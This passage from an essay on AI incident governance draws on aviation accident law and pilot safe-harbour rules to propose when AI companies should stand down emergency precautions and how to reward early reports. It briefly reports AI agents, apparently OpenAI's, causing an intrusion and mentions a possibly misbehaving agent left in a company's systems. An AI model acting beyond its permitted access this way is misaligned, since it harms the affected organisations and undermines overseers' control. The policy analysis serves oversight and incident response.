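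Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 2. The company has until day 12 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, by day 42 at the latest. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order lapses on day 47 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding that the risk exists. A final order issued that day would run for 90 days, to day 137, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

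The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. If the transfer is still unexplained on day 47, the government has to make a finding or let the company restart. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the deadlines may change.

### When an accident starts to look like a crime

An investigation can begin on one assumption and later have to switch to another. Congress added a procedure for this to American aviation law in 2000, after the disputes over TWA Flight 800.

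Under section 1131 of Title 49 of the US Code, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally has priority over other agencies investigating a plane crash. If a federal law enforcement agency tells the Board it suspects a crime, the Board must take steps to preserve the evidence, but it keeps its priority. The FBI takes priority only if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash. Even then, the Board can continue its own investigation.

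This is a good model for AI in several respects. Suspicion alone is enough to protect the evidence, but not to put the police in charge. A named official has to make the decision, so an agency can't take over by being more forceful. And the safety investigators keep looking for a fault that might affect other aircraft.

EgyptAir Flight 990 shows why the handover is delicate. The Boeing 767 dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The recordings pointed to the relief first officer, and within about two weeks the NTSB was preparing to hand the case to the FBI. Egyptian officials objected because a transfer would have publicly signaled that the United States suspected a crime, and the NTSB kept the lead. In 2002 it concluded that the first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it didn't determine why he made them. Egypt's investigators blamed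 a mechanical fault.

An AI company that hands its investigation to the police sends a similar message. It also has to consider that an agent may have acted on its own. Aviation law wasn't designed for that possibility, which is neither an ordinary accident nor the work of a criminal. In July, a rule like this could easily have put the FBI in charge of the Hugging Face case, since the intrusion looked like a crime. When OpenAI's agents turned out to be responsible, the FBI would have needed to return the lead to people who understood agents, but the aviation statute has no procedure for that. An AI version would need one, and it should let the technical investigators share evidence of a continuing danger without first asking the police.

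### Three ways to end the precautions

*Stand-down* is the decision to end emergency measures. A simple rule is to stand down once somebody has proved the cause and dealt with it. Proof alone isn't enough, because it might show that a thief is still inside the network. If the storage provider has gone out of business and the encrypted data is unreadable, the proof may never come. At $4 million a day, the reduced mode would then cost the company nearly $1.5 billion a year, indefinitely, and the company would be under great pressure to accept a weak explanation as proof.

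A second rule is to stand down when the dangerous explanations have become sufficiently unlikely, even if nobody knows which harmless one is true. Suppose that after three weeks there is still a 5 per cent chance that an intruder or a misbehaving agent remains in the company's systems, and that the company has agreed to stand down below 1 per cent. If a month of searching has a 30 per cent chance of finding an intruder or agent that is there, finding nothing lowers the 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent after one month, 2.5 per cent after two and below 1 per cent after five. If a month of searching has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the company has to wait 16 months. If the searches would never find anything, the chance stays at 5 per cent however long they continue.

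This rule allows an unexplained event to be closed, and it gives a company that wants to close it sooner a reason to search harder. But the company will be tempted to overrate its own searches, so someone else has to estimate how good they are. Someone outside the company also needs to choose the 1 per cent threshold in advance.

The company can also reduce the danger without learning more about the cause. For example, separate credentials for every agent and a list of permitted addresses make a repeat harder whichever explanation is true. The NTSB never established for certain what ignited the vapour in the fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, but in 2008 the FAA required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable, which reduces the risk of an explosion whatever the source of the spark.

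The third rule ends the precautions after a fixed period unless somebody renews them, so that officials can't forget a temporary order. FRONTIER's 90-day limit is an example. If the event is never explained, whether the precautions continue depends on who has to prove what. If the government must show on day 137 that the danger persists, and nobody has learned anything since day 2, the order will probably lapse. An intruder could wait for that date. If officials can renew the order on the old facts, it could go on for decades. For example, the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 expires each year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

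A workable rule for the engineer's case would combine the second and third. An outsider would review the precautions every month or so and renew only those that guard against explanations that are still too likely. For example, if investigators had ruled out a thief but not an agent, the company could restore customers' access to advanced biology while keeping the agents frozen. If the company had failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, it would be reasonable to require it to show that restarting was safe. This is hard on a company whose monitor crashed by accident, but without this requirement a company could end the precautions early by losing the evidence.

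FRONTIER's July text already includes a useful part of this. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must withdraw the order early if the company meets them or the risk has gone. The company can apply at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

### Rewarding people who report early

These procedures fail if people don't raise alarms. Suppose an engineer expects to lose a $5,000 bonus for a false alarm and to receive $50,000 for a real one. By the break-even formula, she should speak up only if she thinks the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent. That is 45 times the threshold at which the company should take the model offline, so most of the alarms worth raising would never reach her manager.

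Removing every penalty creates the opposite problem. If she loses nothing by being wrong, she has little reason to spend ten minutes checking whether the company has a new storage provider. The company can avoid both problems by judging her on whether she did the basic checks in time, not on whether the alarm was correct.

For companies, the equivalent is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a company won't face certain penalties if it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends trialling one. American pilots have had something similar since 1976. A pilot who breaks a flying rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the regulator that could punish the pilot.

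Two features of this arrangement wouldn't transfer well to AI. Removing the sender's name from a report of missing frontier weights wouldn't hide who sent it, because only about five companies could have. The arrangement also protects only inadvertent breaches, and the engineer's company wouldn't know on the first night whether it qualified, because it wouldn't yet know the cause. An AI safe harbour should depend on things the company can control by then, such as how soon it called, how complete its account was and whether it kept the logs.

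Critics worry that companies will use safe harbours to escape responsibility for harm they should have prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long raised a similar objection to state laws that keep companies' environmental audits secret or give the companies immunity, arguing that secrecy undermines public trust. Under the agency's own, narrower policy, a company that finds a violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but the agency may still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Violations that did serious harm don't qualify. An AI law could similarly waive penalties for an early report while leaving victims free to sue.

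Legislators also have to check which mistakes an immunity covers. Under FRONTIER's July text, licensed auditors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. They are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe that happens, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Read literally, the immunity doesn't cover a developer's losses from a false alarm, because no catastrophe has happened. An auditor who wrongly clears a model therefore has better protection than one who wrongly raises the alarm, which is the wrong way round for a law meant to catch disasters early.

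Someone also needs to follow up early reports. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations of incidents, and that the voluntary investigations of 2026 were too limited to answer some important questions. It recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, making developers plan repairs, and having somebody check that the repairs are made. FRONTIER's July text would let officials order an extra assessment of the largest developers after a critical safety incident.

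Investigators would get candid answers more easily if their conclusions couldn't be used to decide a lawsuit. American law already keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil claims for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

In California's proposal, the Office of Emergency Services investigates after the state orders a shutdown, which it would do only if the company had failed to act. The engineer's company disconnected its machines within ten minutes of finding the transfer, so the state would not issue an order, and nobody outside the company would have to investigate.
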